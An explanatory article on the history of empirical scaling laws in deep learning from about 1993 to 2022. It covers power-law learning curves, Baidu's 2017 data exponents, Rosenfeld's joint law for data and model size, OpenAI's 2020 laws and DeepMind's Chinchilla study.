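# Early empirical scaling laws for deep learning, 2017 to 2019

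## Learning curves and power laws before 2017

In machine learning, a scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's error from the amount of training data, the size of the model or the computation used to train it. Practitioners had long believed that more of each was better, and between 2017 and 2019 several groups quantified this. *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness, Narang and colleagues, 2017), from the Chinese search company Baidu, measured how error falls as training data grows. In 2018, researchers at OpenAI measured how fast the computation used in the largest training runs was growing. In 2019, Jonathan Rosenfeld and colleagues expressed error as a single function of data and model size. OpenAI's better-known scaling laws followed in 2020, as did forecasts of AI progress based on the growth of computing power.

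Researchers had been plotting error against the amount of training data for decades before 2017, and they had a theory of what the curve should look like.

### The basic quantities

In deep learning, a model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, an algorithm runs the model on examples, measures the error in its outputs, and adjusts each parameter slightly to reduce that error. Three quantities describe the scale of a training run. Model size (N) is the number of parameters. Dataset size (D) is the number of training examples, words or tokens (the pieces into which software splits text). Training compute (C) is the number of arithmetic operations needed to train the model.

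A large enough model can memorize its training examples, so researchers test it on examples held back from training. This gives an estimate of its generalization error, which is how badly it does on data it did not train on. The simplest measure counts mistakes, but for the many models that output probabilities, researchers often use cross-entropy loss. This is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the right answer, averaged over the test examples. A model that always gives the right answer a probability of one half scores 0.69, and one that gives equal probability to each of 1,000 categories scores 6.9. Only a model that is certain and right every time scores zero.

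A learning curve plots generalization error against dataset size. To draw one, a researcher trains a separate model from scratch for each point, say on 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 examples, and tests all of them on the same held-out set.

Many people also use "learning curve" for a plot of error against training time, which tracks a single model as it trains repeatedly on the same data. Viering and Loog (2021), in their review *The Shape of Learning Curves*, call that plot a "training curve" instead. Training curves and curves over dataset size can have quite different shapes, so a description of a curve as "exponential" needs to specify the horizontal axis. Novikov (2026), in *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems*, points out that on a simple enough problem the training curve falls exponentially, by a fixed fraction at each step, while curves over dataset size mostly fall far more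 slowly.

### Power laws

The slower kind of fall usually looks like a power law:

error = a × D^(−β)

Here the constant a sets the overall level of error, and the exponent β sets how fast error falls as data grows. Multiplying the data by k multiplies the error by k^(−β), whatever the starting amount of data. Halving the error therefore takes 2^(1/β) times as much data, a factor that is extremely sensitive to β.

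| Exponent β | Data needed to halve the error | Error left after 10 times the data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times | 10% |
| 0.5 | 4 times | 32% |
| 0.3 | about 10 times | 50% |
| 0.1 | about 1,000 times | 79% |

Taking logarithms of both sides gives log(error) = log(a) − β × log(D). A power law is therefore a straight line with slope −β on a plot with logarithmic axes, where each step along an axis multiplies the value by ten. Researchers can read the exponent from the slope and extend the line to estimate the error with more data.

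Real learning curves cannot stay straight on a logarithmic plot forever, because some error remains however much data, model size or compute one adds. Some photographs are too blurred to identify, some labels are wrong, and no one can predict the next word of a sentence with certainty. Including this irreducible error, E, changes the formula to error = a × D^(−β) + E. If a = 1, β = 0.5 and E = 0.05, the error is 0.15 at 100 examples, 0.06 at 10,000 and 0.051 at a million, so the curve gradually flattens. Fitting a straight line to such data can underestimate the exponent. A line through the first two of these points gives an exponent of about 0.2, although the true value is 0.5. The curve for a model of fixed size also flattens, but at a higher error, because the remaining error includes whatever the model is too small to capture.

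### Why theorists expected exponents of 0.5 or 1

Suppose a learning algorithm picks the candidate rule that makes the fewest mistakes on D examples. Each rule's error rate on those examples typically differs from its true error rate by about 1/√D, just as a poll of D people typically misses the true share by about that much. The algorithm can therefore choose a rule whose true error rate is about 1/√D higher than the best candidate's, which corresponds to a power law with exponent 0.5.

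If one of the candidates is perfect, however, the algorithm can discard any rule at its first mistake. A rule with a true error rate r makes no mistakes on D examples with probability (1 − r)^D, or roughly e^(−rD), which is tiny once r is several times larger than 1/D. The remaining rules have an error rate of about 1/D, so the exponent is 1. The formal versions that Novikov sets out add a factor for the richness of the set of candidates (and, in the perfect case, a logarithm of D), but the two exponents stay the same.

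An appendix by Hestness and colleagues works through a very simple example of a power-law learning curve. The model estimates the bias of a fair coin by tossing it i times and taking the proportion of heads, and its error is the distance between that proportion and one half. With two tosses, the estimate is equally likely to be off by 0.5 (two heads or two tails) or exactly right (one of each), so the expected error is 0.25. For any even number of tosses, the expected error is the number of ways to get exactly half heads, divided by 2^(i+1). By Stirling's approximation for factorials, this is roughly 1/√(2πi). The expected error is about 0.04 after 100 tosses and 0.004 after 10,000, so a hundred times as much data reduces the error to a tenth, which corresponds to an exponent of 0.5. The exponent also depends on how error is measured. If one squares each error before averaging, the expected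 error is 1/(4i) and the exponent is 1.

*Four Types of Learning Curves* (Amari, Fujita and Shinomoto, 1992) derived four forms of learning curve for neural networks and similar learners. Three are power laws, with exponents of 1, 2 and 0.5, and the fourth is a constant plus a term with exponent 1. Which form applies depends on whether the examples and the machine are noisy. Amari's *A universal theorem on learning curves* (1993) proved that with noiseless examples, an entropy-based measure of error falls as N/D for such learners, whatever the architecture.

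Many of these exponents come from guarantees about the worst possible distribution of data, which limits their use in practice. Viering and Loog stress that the curve for one actual problem can fall much faster than the guarantee, even exponentially. Classical theory also included much smaller exponents. If the target function is assumed only to be smooth, the best guaranteed exponent is 2s/(2s + d), where s measures the smoothness and d is the number of input dimensions. With s = 2 and d = 100, that is about 0.04. But the formula did not predict the exponents for photographs or sentences. Baidu later measured exponents of 0.07 to 0.35, which matched neither 0.5 nor 1.

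### Early measurements

In *Learning Curves* (1993), Cortes, Jackel and colleagues at AT&T Bell Laboratories did not have time to train every candidate network design on their full collection of 60,000 handwritten digits, because training just one network took three weeks. Comparing the designs on a small subset is faster but risky, since learning curves can cross and the best design at 10,000 examples may be worse than another at 20,000.

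They extrapolated instead, modelling the error on test examples as a floor plus b × D^(−β), and the error on training examples as the same floor minus the same term. Adding the two errors cancels the power law and leaves twice the floor. Subtracting them cancels the floor, which would otherwise bend the line on logarithmic axes, and leaves 2b × D^(−β), which plots as a straight line. They then applied the method to a modified version of LeNet, an early digit-reading network. From three smaller runs, they predicted that the modified network, trained on all 60,000 digits, would make fewer than half as many errors as the original. When they carried out the full three-week training run, the measured error was close to the prediction.

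Cortes and colleagues found exponents between 0.5 and 1, as the theory of the time predicted. They also noticed that harder tasks had smaller exponents, which no theory they knew of explained. Their networks were tiny by later standards and their most demanding test used one kind of data, but their method was already the full procedure of a scaling law, which is to fit a curve to small training runs, extrapolate it, and decide whether to do the large run.

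At Microsoft Research, Banko and Brill (2001) studied the effect of scale directly in *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation*. They were working on a grammar checker and wondered whether to spend their time on better algorithms or on more text. Their task was to choose between words that people confuse, such as "then" and "than" or "principal" and "principle". Any well-edited text already contains the right answers, so nobody has to label anything. They trained four simple learning methods on up to a billion words, a thousand times more than anyone had used for this problem, and tested them on a million words of the *Wall Street Journal*.

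Accuracy kept rising by a roughly constant amount with every tenfold increase in text, and none of the methods was near a plateau at a million words, the standard amount at the time. In a companion paper, *Mitigating the Paucity-of-Data Problem*, Banko and Brill showed that the curve up to a million words seems to level off when plotted on a linear axis, which could have led the field to expect a plateau. They also found that the worst method with about 20 million words beat the best one with a million, and that a simple memory-based method went from among the best at a million words to the worst at a billion. The Bell Labs group had worried about learning curves crossing in this way, and the result made many published comparisons on small datasets look doubtful.

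Their figures also allow a rough check against theory. In one experiment, going from a million to a billion words cut the error on "then" and "than" from 3.8% to 1.2%, and on "among" and "between" from 18.2% to 9.8%. If the errors followed power laws, the exponents were about 0.16 and 0.09. Two points cannot establish a power law, but both values are far below 0.5.

The next large measurement came from speech recognition. In *Deep Speech 2* (2015), Dario Amodei, Greg Diamos and many colleagues at Baidu trained a network of 68 million parameters on random samples of their English recordings, from 120 hours up to 12,000. The word error rate, roughly the percentage of words the system gets wrong, fell from 29.2% at 120 hours to 13.8% at 1,200 and 8.5% at 12,000. They called this a power law, with error falling by about 40% for each tenfold increase in data. Diamos later co-wrote the 2017 Baidu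 study, and Amodei co-wrote the 2018 OpenAI analysis of compute.

Their numbers only partly fit that description. The first tenfold increase cut the error by 53% and the second by 39%, which correspond to exponents of about 0.33 and 0.21, so the line bends on logarithmic axes. Their noisier test set shows the same slowdown. A plausible reason is that the model, which stayed the same size throughout, began to run out of capacity. In a separate experiment, with the full dataset and a slightly different design, they enlarged the network from 18 million to 100 million parameters, and the error fell from 10.6% to 7.7%. Both data and model size clearly mattered, but the experiments varied only one at a time.

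Sun, Shrivastava and colleagues (2017), in *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era*, studied how performance on image tasks changes with more training data. Processors and networks had grown enormously in five years, but researchers were still training on ImageNet, a collection of about a million labelled pictures. The group, mostly at Google, had an internal collection of 300 million images labelled by software, with about a fifth of the labels wrong. They trained networks on 10, 30, 100 and 300 million of these images, then adapted each network to other tasks such as finding objects in a scene. They concluded that performance "increases logarithmically based on volume of training data", meaning that each tenfold increase added about the same number of points. Larger networks gained more from the full collection. On one object-detection test, a 152-layer network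 scored about 3 points higher than with ImageNet training, while a 50-layer network scored 1.9 points higher.

Viering and Loog argue that the logarithmic formula must eventually fail, because these scores have a maximum and a logarithm grows without limit. Four points over a thirtyfold range are also not enough to distinguish a logarithm from a shallow power law. If error fell with an exponent of 0.1, the three steps from 10 to 300 million images would remove about 10%, 10% and 8% of the starting error, which would look nearly equal on a graph. Banko and Brill's curves are ambiguous in the same way. Sun and colleagues thought they had understated the effect of data, because they used training settings tuned for a million images and one run on the full collection already took two months on 50 processors.

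By the middle of 2017, there were good measurements for digits, confusable words, speech and images, but each group had used its own error measure, and the groups did not agree on the formula. Results from simpler models added to the uncertainty. Viering and Loog describe a study of decision trees on 121 datasets, where an exponential curve fitted best in 64 cases and a power law in 13. No one had shown that a single formula held across the fields of deep learning.

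Even less was known about how large a model should be for a given amount of data. Banko and Brill had plotted the size of the representations stored by two of their methods against the amount of training text, and Hestness and colleagues later estimated from that plot that size grew roughly as D^0.72, where D is the amount of text. Theory suggested an exponent between 0.5 and 1. But no one had searched for the best model size at each of a range of dataset sizes in several fields.

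## Baidu's 2017 measurements of error against training data

Hestness and colleagues carried out that search in four fields: machine translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. The experiments used about 50 years of graphics processor (GPU) time, and the longest single run took six weeks.

### How the measurement worked

The group started each experiment with a network that had recently been among the best on a large dataset, and reproduced its published result. They shuffled the dataset so that any part of it would resemble the whole, then took training sets of increasing size from it, called shards. Each shard was about twice as large as the one before (0.1% of the examples, 0.2%, 0.4% and so on), and the sizes spanned two to three orders of magnitude. They scored every model on the same validation set, which shared no examples with any shard.

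Then they looked for the best model size for each shard. On the smallest one, they trained many reduced versions of the network, with fewer or narrower layers, and kept the version with the lowest validation error. They used its size to estimate roughly what would suit the next shard, then trained new candidates there and again kept the best. In most cases they also varied the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters, and the batch size, the number of examples used in each step. The final learning curve joins the best result on each shard.

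The Baidu researchers also removed most regularization, techniques that discourage a network from memorizing its training examples. This left the number of parameters as the main limit on what a network could fit. It probably also made large networks overfit small shards sooner, so the best network sizes might have been larger with the usual regularization.

### The exponents

Most of the networks were recurrent, meaning they process a sequence one item at a time while keeping a running memory. LSTMs (long short-term memory networks) were the standard kind, and recurrent highway networks were a newer design. The image networks were ResNets, which have connections that skip layers.

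| Task | Network | Error measure | Exponent β | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German-to-English translation | LSTM | wrong tokens | 0.128 | about 220 times |
| Predicting the next word | LSTM | cross-entropy | 0.066 | about 36,000 times |
| Predicting the next word | recurrent highway | cross-entropy | 0.070 | about 20,000 times |
| Predicting the next character | recurrent highway | cross-entropy | 0.094 | about 1,600 times |
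| ImageNet classification | ResNet | wrong first guess | 0.309 | about 9 times |
| ImageNet classification | ResNet | cross-entropy | 0.350 | about 7 times |
| Speech recognition | Deep Speech 2 | wrong characters | 0.299 | about 10 times |
| Speech recognition | LSTM with attention | wrong characters | 0.296 | about 10 times |

Baidu trained its word-level language models on 0.1% to 40% of a billion-word text dataset. With an exponent of 0.066, the loss falls by only about a third over that 400-fold range. Halving the loss reached at the top of the range would take about 14 trillion words of training data, if the power law held that far.

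Halving the error is a bigger achievement in some rows than in others. When a language model's cross-entropy drops from 4 to 2, the typical probability it gives the right word rises from 1 in 55 to 1 in 7, which is a large improvement. The choice of measure also changes the exponent. When Hestness and colleagues counted an ImageNet answer as right if the correct label was among the network's top five guesses, the exponent rose from 0.309 to 0.488 for the same task and kind of network. Even when both are measured by cross-entropy, though, language models improve much more slowly than image models.

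The power laws in the table have no term for irreducible error, so they may understate the exponents for text. If a loss falls from 5 to 3.4 over a 400-fold increase in data, a straight-line fit gives an exponent of 0.064. If 1.5 of that loss is irreducible, the exponent is about 0.10, still far below the classical 0.5.

### Fixed models and best models

In its first translation experiment, the group used the same network size for every shard of the training data, as classical theory assumes. Networks with 17 million and 48 million parameters gave exponents of 0.36 and 0.30. Choosing the best size for each shard gave an exponent of 0.128, so the error of the better models seems to fall more slowly as the training data grows.

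The two kinds of exponent measure different things. For a fixed network, Hestness and colleagues fitted a × D^(−β) + γ, where γ is the error that remains once the network has run out of capacity. β describes only how fast the part above γ shrinks. If a network had γ = 0.30, a total error of 0.60 and β = 0.36, ten times as much data would cut the part above γ from 0.30 to 0.13 and the total to 0.43. Another tenfold increase would cut the total to 0.36. On logarithmic axes, the total would fall with a slope of 0.14 over the first step and 0.08 over the second, although β is 0.36 throughout.

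The best-size curve switches to a larger network before the smaller one flattens out. It therefore keeps a steady slope for longer, and no single network in the search does better at any data size. The figure of 0.128 is rough, since the group got it by projecting the trend forward, and the errors on the largest shards drifted above the line.

The speech experiments show the same flattening. A network with 1.7 million parameters stopped improving at about 170 hours of audio, and one with 6 million stopped at about 860 hours. A network with 87 million parameters stayed close to the best-size trend up to a much larger amount of audio. This makes limited capacity a more likely reason for the bend in the earlier Deep Speech 2 results, which came from a network of one size.

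### Three regions

Hestness and colleagues divided the learning curve of a real task into three regions. In the first, the network has so little data that it can only guess. On ImageNet this lasted until about 25 images per category, with error rates near 99.9%. In the second, the power-law region, each new example reduces the error. In the third, the curve flattens at the irreducible error. They had seen this third region only in toy problems, not in any of their real tasks.

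ImageNet's power-law region ran from about 25 to 800 images per category. These five doublings are enough to show a steady trend but not to rule out other formulas that give similar curves over a short range.

Some error curves rose above the line on the largest shards, starting at 10% of the text for word models and 2% for character models. The group suspected poor tuning and searched harder, and larger batches and learning rates usually closed much of the gap. These better results prove that the earlier ones were not the limit, but searching harder whenever a point misses the line, and stopping once it lands there, tends to produce straight lines.

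### How model size grew with data

The best model size N also grew as a power law in the amount of training data D, N ∝ D^p. The exponent p was 0.57 for ImageNet. For word models, it was 0.69 with two-layer LSTMs and recurrent highway networks, and 0.78 with four-layer LSTMs. For character models, it was 0.78 or 0.92, depending on the optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts the parameters. The group gave no such exponent for translation or speech.

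All of these exponents are below 1, so the best model size grows more slowly than the amount of data. With ten times as much data, the best model had about 3.7 times as many parameters on ImageNet and 4.9 times as many in the word models. Training compute is roughly proportional to model size multiplied by the amount of data processed, so a tenfold increase in data for the word models takes about 49 times as much compute and lowers the loss by 14%.

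"Best" here means the lowest validation error regardless of how much compute is used, not the best use of a fixed compute budget. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI took the opposite view, that model size should grow faster than data.

### Does a better architecture change the exponent?

The most disputed claim in the Baidu paper is that better architectures and optimizers lower the learning curve but do not make it steeper. If so, the curves of two designs would be parallel lines on logarithmic axes, and the worse design would need a fixed multiple of the better design's data to reach the same loss at any scale. In the character models, for instance, the optimizer Adam gave losses about 5% lower than plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD). With an exponent of 0.095, SGD would need about 1.7 times as much data to match Adam, whether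 Adam is trained on a million characters or a billion. If the exponents differ, the multiple keeps growing with the dataset, and a design with higher loss than another on a small dataset can overtake it on a large one.

Hestness and colleagues concluded from this that researchers could compare designs on small datasets and scale up the best one. They added that the dataset must be large enough to be in the power-law region, and that even then a badly tuned network can do no better than guessing. Banko and Brill's learning curves had crossed, which counts against this advice, although they used much simpler methods.

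The evidence came from a few close matches:

- On words, LSTMs with two and four layers and recurrent highway networks had nearly the same exponent, although the four-layer LSTMs were about 1.5% less accurate.
- On characters, SGD gave 0.0936 and Adam 0.0954.
- On speech, Deep Speech 2 and a network with attention, a mechanism for picking out the relevant parts of the input, gave 0.299 and 0.296.

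These matches are striking, but the networks that produced them were all largely recurrent. The image results came only from ResNets. The study did not include the Transformer, which Google researchers had introduced earlier in 2017 and which uses attention instead of recurrence.

The measurements also don't rule out differences in the exponent that would matter in extrapolation. The main text puts the exponents for all the word models within 1% of 0.0656, but a table in the appendix lists 0.070 for recurrent highway networks. Over the experiment's 400-fold range of data sizes, the gap between 0.066 and 0.070 changes the loss by only about 2%, but in a longer projection it nearly halves the data needed to halve the loss.

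#### LSTMs against Transformers

Kaplan and colleagues compared LSTMs with Transformers of equal size on the same web text. The LSTMs predicted tokens near the start of a passage just as well as the Transformers, but did worse on later tokens. The Transformers' advantage therefore came from making better use of long context, which Baidu's comparisons between recurrent networks could not have shown. Among Transformers, architecture mattered little. At a fixed number of parameters, changing the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 had only a slight effect on the loss.

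Kaplan and colleagues measured a data exponent of 0.095 for Transformers, compared with Baidu's 0.066 for word-level LSTMs. The two studies also used different text, vocabularies and ways of choosing model size, so the difference in exponents cannot be attributed to the architecture.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) ran a more direct test in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They trained LSTMs and Transformers of about 1.6 to 29 million parameters on the same web text, tuning the learning rate separately for each design. They subtracted an estimated irreducible loss of 1.9 and fitted a power law to the best loss at each level of compute. The exponent was 0.067 for LSTMs and 0.093 for a modern Transformer. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a fairly high loss and 29 times as much to reach a lower one.

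Gundlach and colleagues also built an older-style Transformer by undoing four improvements made since 2017, and its exponent was 0.089, almost the same as the modern Transformer's. Switching from Adam to SGD also made little difference, though training became less stable. This evidence suggests that Baidu was right about optimizers and most small design changes, but that the move from LSTMs to Transformers was an exception. They also cite a 2021 study by Droppo and Elibol, which found that Transformers scaled more steeply than LSTMs in models of speech sounds.

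This does not cleanly refute Baidu's claim, which was about data, because a compute exponent blends the effect of data with that of model size. The LSTMs may have a lower compute exponent only because they make poorer use of extra parameters. The models were also tiny by current standards, and far fewer people have worked out how to tune LSTMs at scale than transformers. The long-range estimates are also sensitive to the exponents. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that all the changes they reviewed together made training about 3,360 times more efficient at 2023 levels of compute. If the gap between the two exponents were 25% smaller or larger, that figure could be anywhere from 485 to 35,860.

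#### The debate in 2026

*How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) still describes Baidu's position as the conventional wisdom. The paper's main recent example is Muon, a new optimizer that is about 40% more compute-efficient than a standard version of Adam across a range of scales, if researchers adjust its settings correctly as models grow. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) goes further and proposes that wide classes of architectures share fixed exponents, so research should focus on the constants.

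There are counterexamples outside language. Some networks that predict the forces between atoms have a symmetry built in, so that if the molecule rotates, the predicted forces rotate with it. *Coupled Scaling* (Ngo and Ravanbakhsh, 2026) found that building in this symmetry changes the exponents for data, model size and compute. An ordinary network has to learn the symmetry from examples, so the advantage of building it in plausibly grows with scale.

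The contrary evidence on optimizers comes from a simplified setting. Ramani and Jain (2026), in *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws*, studied random-feature regression, which trains only the last layer of a model and keeps the other parts random and fixed. On data with statistics like those of language, the exponent for model size was 0.12 with ordinary gradient descent and 0.31 with an optimizer that rescales each step to suit the shape of the problem. They leave open whether this difference carries over to large language models, and Muon's constant advantage suggests that much of it may not.

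Hestness and colleagues thought that changing the data was more likely to beat the power law, and suggested filtering as one method. Gundlach and colleagues cite a 2022 result by Sorscher and colleagues that error can even fall exponentially if one discards the right examples, although most web datasets in use differ far less than that.

### Why the exponents are small

Baidu's exponents had no theoretical explanation in 2017. Marcus Hutter offered a very simple one in *Learning Curve Theory* (2021). He imagined a learner that only memorizes. Each example has one of infinitely many features, each feature has one correct label, and the learner labels an example correctly only if it has seen that feature before.

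Suppose that the feature of rank i turns up with a frequency proportional to i^(−(1+α)), so that a few features are common and a great many are rare. After D examples, the learner has probably met the features with a frequency above about 1/D, which are roughly the first D^(1/(1+α)) of them. The combined frequency of all features beyond rank k is proportional to k^(−α). Putting that rank in for k gives the error:

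error ∝ D^(−α/(1+α))

An exponent of 0.5 requires frequencies that fall as 1/i². For Baidu's 0.066, they must fall as about 1/i^1.07, which is close to Zipf's law, the observation that a word's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank. Rare features then make up so much of the data that the learner keeps encountering new ones. The match with language is suggestive, but a suitable α can produce any exponent between 0 and 1, so the formula cannot predict the exponent until someone measures the frequencies separately. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023) applies similar reasoning to skills that a network learns in order of how often they are useful.

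*Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (Bahri et al., 2024) develops another explanation, based on geometry. If the data lie on a surface with d dimensions, the distance between neighbouring examples shrinks as D^(−1/d), where D is the number of training examples. A network that fills in the gaps between its training examples should then have an error exponent proportional to 1/d. The exponent therefore depends on the dimension of the surface, not the number of inputs. Baidu's ImageNet pictures had about 150,000 input values each, for which the classical smoothness formula would give an exponent of about 0.00003. The measured exponent was 0.35, which implies that natural images vary in far fewer ways than their pixels could.

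Both explanations trace the exponent to the data, which fits Baidu's finding that the exponent varied much more between fields than between networks. The gap between LSTMs and Transformers trained on the same text is harder to explain this way. *Coupled Scaling* describes another possibility, from Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. The features then overlap, which adds to the loss by an amount that depends on both how common each feature is and how the network stores what it has learned.

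## One formula for data and model size, and OpenAI's 2020 laws

Baidu's learning curves show the lowest error the group could reach with each amount of data, but not the error of a particular network, such as one a quarter of the best size trained on half the data. Anyone with a limited budget needs to know that error, because a smaller network is cheaper and may be nearly as good. Baidu's method also required searching for the best network at every scale, including the most expensive.

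In *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales*, Rosenfeld et al. (2019) looked for a joint law, a single formula that gives error from model size and dataset size. They wanted to fit it to small runs and use it to predict the error of large ones.

### Deriving the joint law

The group trained networks on a grid of model sizes and dataset sizes. With the dataset fixed, the error fell as a power law as the network grew, then levelled off at a value that depended on the amount of data. With the network fixed, the error fell in the same way as data was added, as Baidu had also found, and its final value depended on the size of the network.

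Suppose the network grows without limit. The error that remains depends only on the data, and it still falls as a power law when data are added, so it must be a/D^β + E. If the data grow without limit instead, the same reasoning gives b/N^α + E. The simplest formula that agrees with both limits is

error = a/D^β + b/N^α + E

β is the exponent for data, α the exponent for model size and E the irreducible error. The other two terms are the extra error from having too little data and too small a network. If the data term is 0.20, the model term is 0.02 and both exponents are 0.5, doubling the data reduces the error by about 0.06, while doubling the network reduces it by about 0.006. Rosenfeld and colleagues called the formula a good approximation and did not claim that it was the true law.

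The sum also grows without limit as N or D shrinks, but a real classifier trained on almost no data guesses. With ten equally common categories, guessing is wrong 90% of the time. The group therefore multiplied the guessing error by a fraction that is close to 1 when the sum is large and proportional to the sum when it is small. They chose this particular correction for convenience.

### Testing it on larger runs

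They tested the formula on six image datasets and three text datasets, with 42 to 49 combinations of model size and dataset size for each. On ImageNet, the smallest network had about 1/4,000 as many parameters as the full-size one, and the smallest training set had 1/64 of the images. The formula has at most six adjustable numbers. When they fitted it to 90% of the combinations and predicted the rest, the predictions were off by less than 1% on average, with a standard deviation below 5%.

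As a harder test, the group used the formula to extrapolate. They fitted it to networks with up to 1/16 of the full number of parameters, trained on up to 1/8 of the data, and predicted the results of runs with both more parameters and more data. The mean deviation was 4.5% on ImageNet and 0.5% on WikiText-103, a collection of 100 million words. These percentages are relative, so a 4.5% deviation from a true error rate of 30% would mean a prediction of about 31.4%. Overestimates and underestimates cancel in these averages, and the standard deviations were 4.7% on ImageNet and 1.7% on WikiText-103.

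On ImageNet, this meant using 20 small runs to predict 6 larger ones. If the compute for a run is proportional to N × D, the 20 small runs together used about a fiftieth of the compute of one full-size run. This matches the fiftyfold saving in *Predicting how well neural networks will scale*, an announcement from MIT CSAIL, where most of the work took place.

The main limitation is that Rosenfeld and colleagues kept the learning rate, regularization and other training settings the same at every scale, which helped reduce the computation needed. If large networks need different settings, the formula predicts the error of badly tuned large networks, and retuning at each size, as Baidu did, could give different exponents. Rosenfeld's group also repeated the image experiments with other architectures and optimizers on one dataset, and the formula fitted about as well.

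### The cheapest way to reach a given error

The joint law also shows how to divide a compute budget. If every run makes the same number of passes through its data, training compute is proportional to N × D. To reach a target error with the least compute, one therefore minimizes N × D while keeping a/D^β + b/N^α constant.

Suppose that a researcher makes the network 1% larger and the dataset 1% smaller, which leaves the cost almost unchanged. The model term falls by about α percent and the data term rises by about β percent. If the fall is larger than the rise, the swap has reduced the error for free, so the original split was not the best one. If the rise is larger, the opposite swap helps. The split is compute-optimal only when the two changes cancel:

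α × b/N^α = β × a/D^β

D should therefore grow in proportion to N^(α/β). Since C is proportional to N × D, the best model size grows as C^(β/(α+β)) and the best dataset size as C^(α/(α+β)). If the exponents are equal, a hundred times as much compute should go into a model ten times as large, trained on ten times as much data. Rosenfeld and colleagues gave the balance condition as an example use of their formula.

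### OpenAI's power laws

In January 2020, Kaplan and colleagues published a much larger study of a single task, predicting the next token of web text. They trained Transformers ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, on 22 million to 23 billion tokens. They found that the loss followed a power law in each of model size, dataset size and training compute, when the other two were not limiting performance.

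| Quantity | Exponent | Fall in loss from ten times as much |
|---|---|---|
| Model size N | 0.076 | 16% |
| Dataset size D | 0.095 | 20% |
| Training compute C | 0.050 | 11% |

OpenAI's researchers estimated training compute as C ≈ 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the total number of tokens the model processes in training. For each token, each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter.

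Their joint law combines model size and data differently:

loss = [(N₀/N)^(α/β) + D₀/D]^β

N₀ and D₀ are fitted constants. With unlimited data, the formula reduces to the power law for model size, and with an unlimited model, it reduces to the one for data. It has no irreducible term, so it allows the loss to fall to zero. Kaplan and colleagues knew this was impossible for natural language, but they saw no sign of the loss levelling off in the range they studied. They chose this form partly because they expected the penalty from overfitting to shrink as 1/D on very large datasets, an argument they described as speculative.

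Fitting power laws to small runs and extrapolating them was already established, and Rosenfeld and colleagues had published a joint law for data and model size in 2019. The 2020 paper was new in its focus on Transformers, the range of sizes it covered and its treatment of compute as a variable with its own law. It also recommended spending a fixed compute budget on a very large model and stopping well before convergence, when the loss was still about 10% above the level it would eventually reach. Compared with training a smaller model to within 2% of its final loss, this approach reached the same loss with 2.7 times as many parameters but 65% less compute.

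On this analysis, the best model size grows with compute C as C^0.73, and the amount of data grows as C^0.27. With ten times as much compute, the best choice is therefore a model 5.4 times as large, trained on 1.9 times as much data.

Kaplan and colleagues noticed that these laws could not all hold indefinitely. If data grow this slowly, the data law eventually predicts less improvement than the compute law. They estimated that the two would start to conflict at around 10,000 petaflop/s-days, a trillion parameters and a loss of 1.7, though the compute and parameter figures could be off by about a factor of ten in either direction. They described this point as many orders of magnitude away. DeepMind's language model Gopher, described in 2021, used about 6,700 petaflop/s-days.

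OpenAI's paper cites Banko and Brill for early power laws in data and calls the work of Hestness and colleagues perhaps the closest to its own. It also says that Rosenfeld and colleagues had fitted a similar formula, and a footnote adds that their paper appeared after OpenAI's work was complete. Rosenfeld's doctoral thesis, *Scaling Laws for Deep Learning* (2021), dates the first preprint of the group's paper to 2019. The two groups therefore seem to have found joint laws independently, with Rosenfeld's group publishing first.

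### How much data does a larger model need?

Kaplan and colleagues pointed out that their finding, that data could grow more slowly than model size, was the reverse of Baidu's. Two years later, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, a DeepMind study, concluded that model size and data should grow at the same rate. For a model eight times larger, the answers are:

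| Study | What it optimized or limited | Extra data |
|---|---|---|
| Hestness and colleagues, word models | lowest error on a given dataset | about 20 times |
| Kaplan and colleagues | small penalty from overfitting | about 5 times |
| Kaplan and colleagues | lowest loss for a given compute budget | about 2.2 times |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | lowest loss for a given compute budget | about 8 times |

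The figures of 20 and 5 measure different things. With little regularization, Hestness and colleagues found that the best model size N grew with dataset size D as D^0.69 for most of the word models. This means D ∝ N^1.45, so a model 8 times larger is the best size for a dataset about 20 times larger.

Kaplan and colleagues used regularization and stopped each run when its test loss no longer fell, so they expected a larger model always to do at least as well. They asked instead how much data would keep the penalty from overfitting below about 0.02, roughly the variation between runs with different random starting points. That amount grew as N^0.74, so a model 8 times larger needs about 5 times as much data. Neither calculation addresses how to spend a compute budget, and the figures that conflict are 2.2 and 8.

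#### Chinchilla

Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 Transformers with 70 million to 16 billion parameters and used three methods to estimate the best split of compute between model size and data. First, they compared the training curves of models of many sizes and picked the run with the lowest loss at each level of compute. Second, they fixed nine compute budgets, varied the model size within each and found the size at the bottom of the resulting loss curve. Third, they fitted a formula for loss in terms of model size and data to all the runs. The exponents for how the best model size grows with compute were 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46, compared with OpenAI's 0.73.

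They then trained a model called Chinchilla with roughly the same compute as Gopher. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, and Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, and Gopher scored 60.0%. They had only these two runs at that scale, and they also changed the optimizer. A smaller experiment compared their formula with OpenAI's more directly. With 10^21 operations, a 2.8-billion-parameter model, close to the size they recommended, reached a lower loss than a 4.74-billion-parameter model, close to the size given by OpenAI's law.

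Their fitted joint law has the same form as the core of Rosenfeld's:

loss = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

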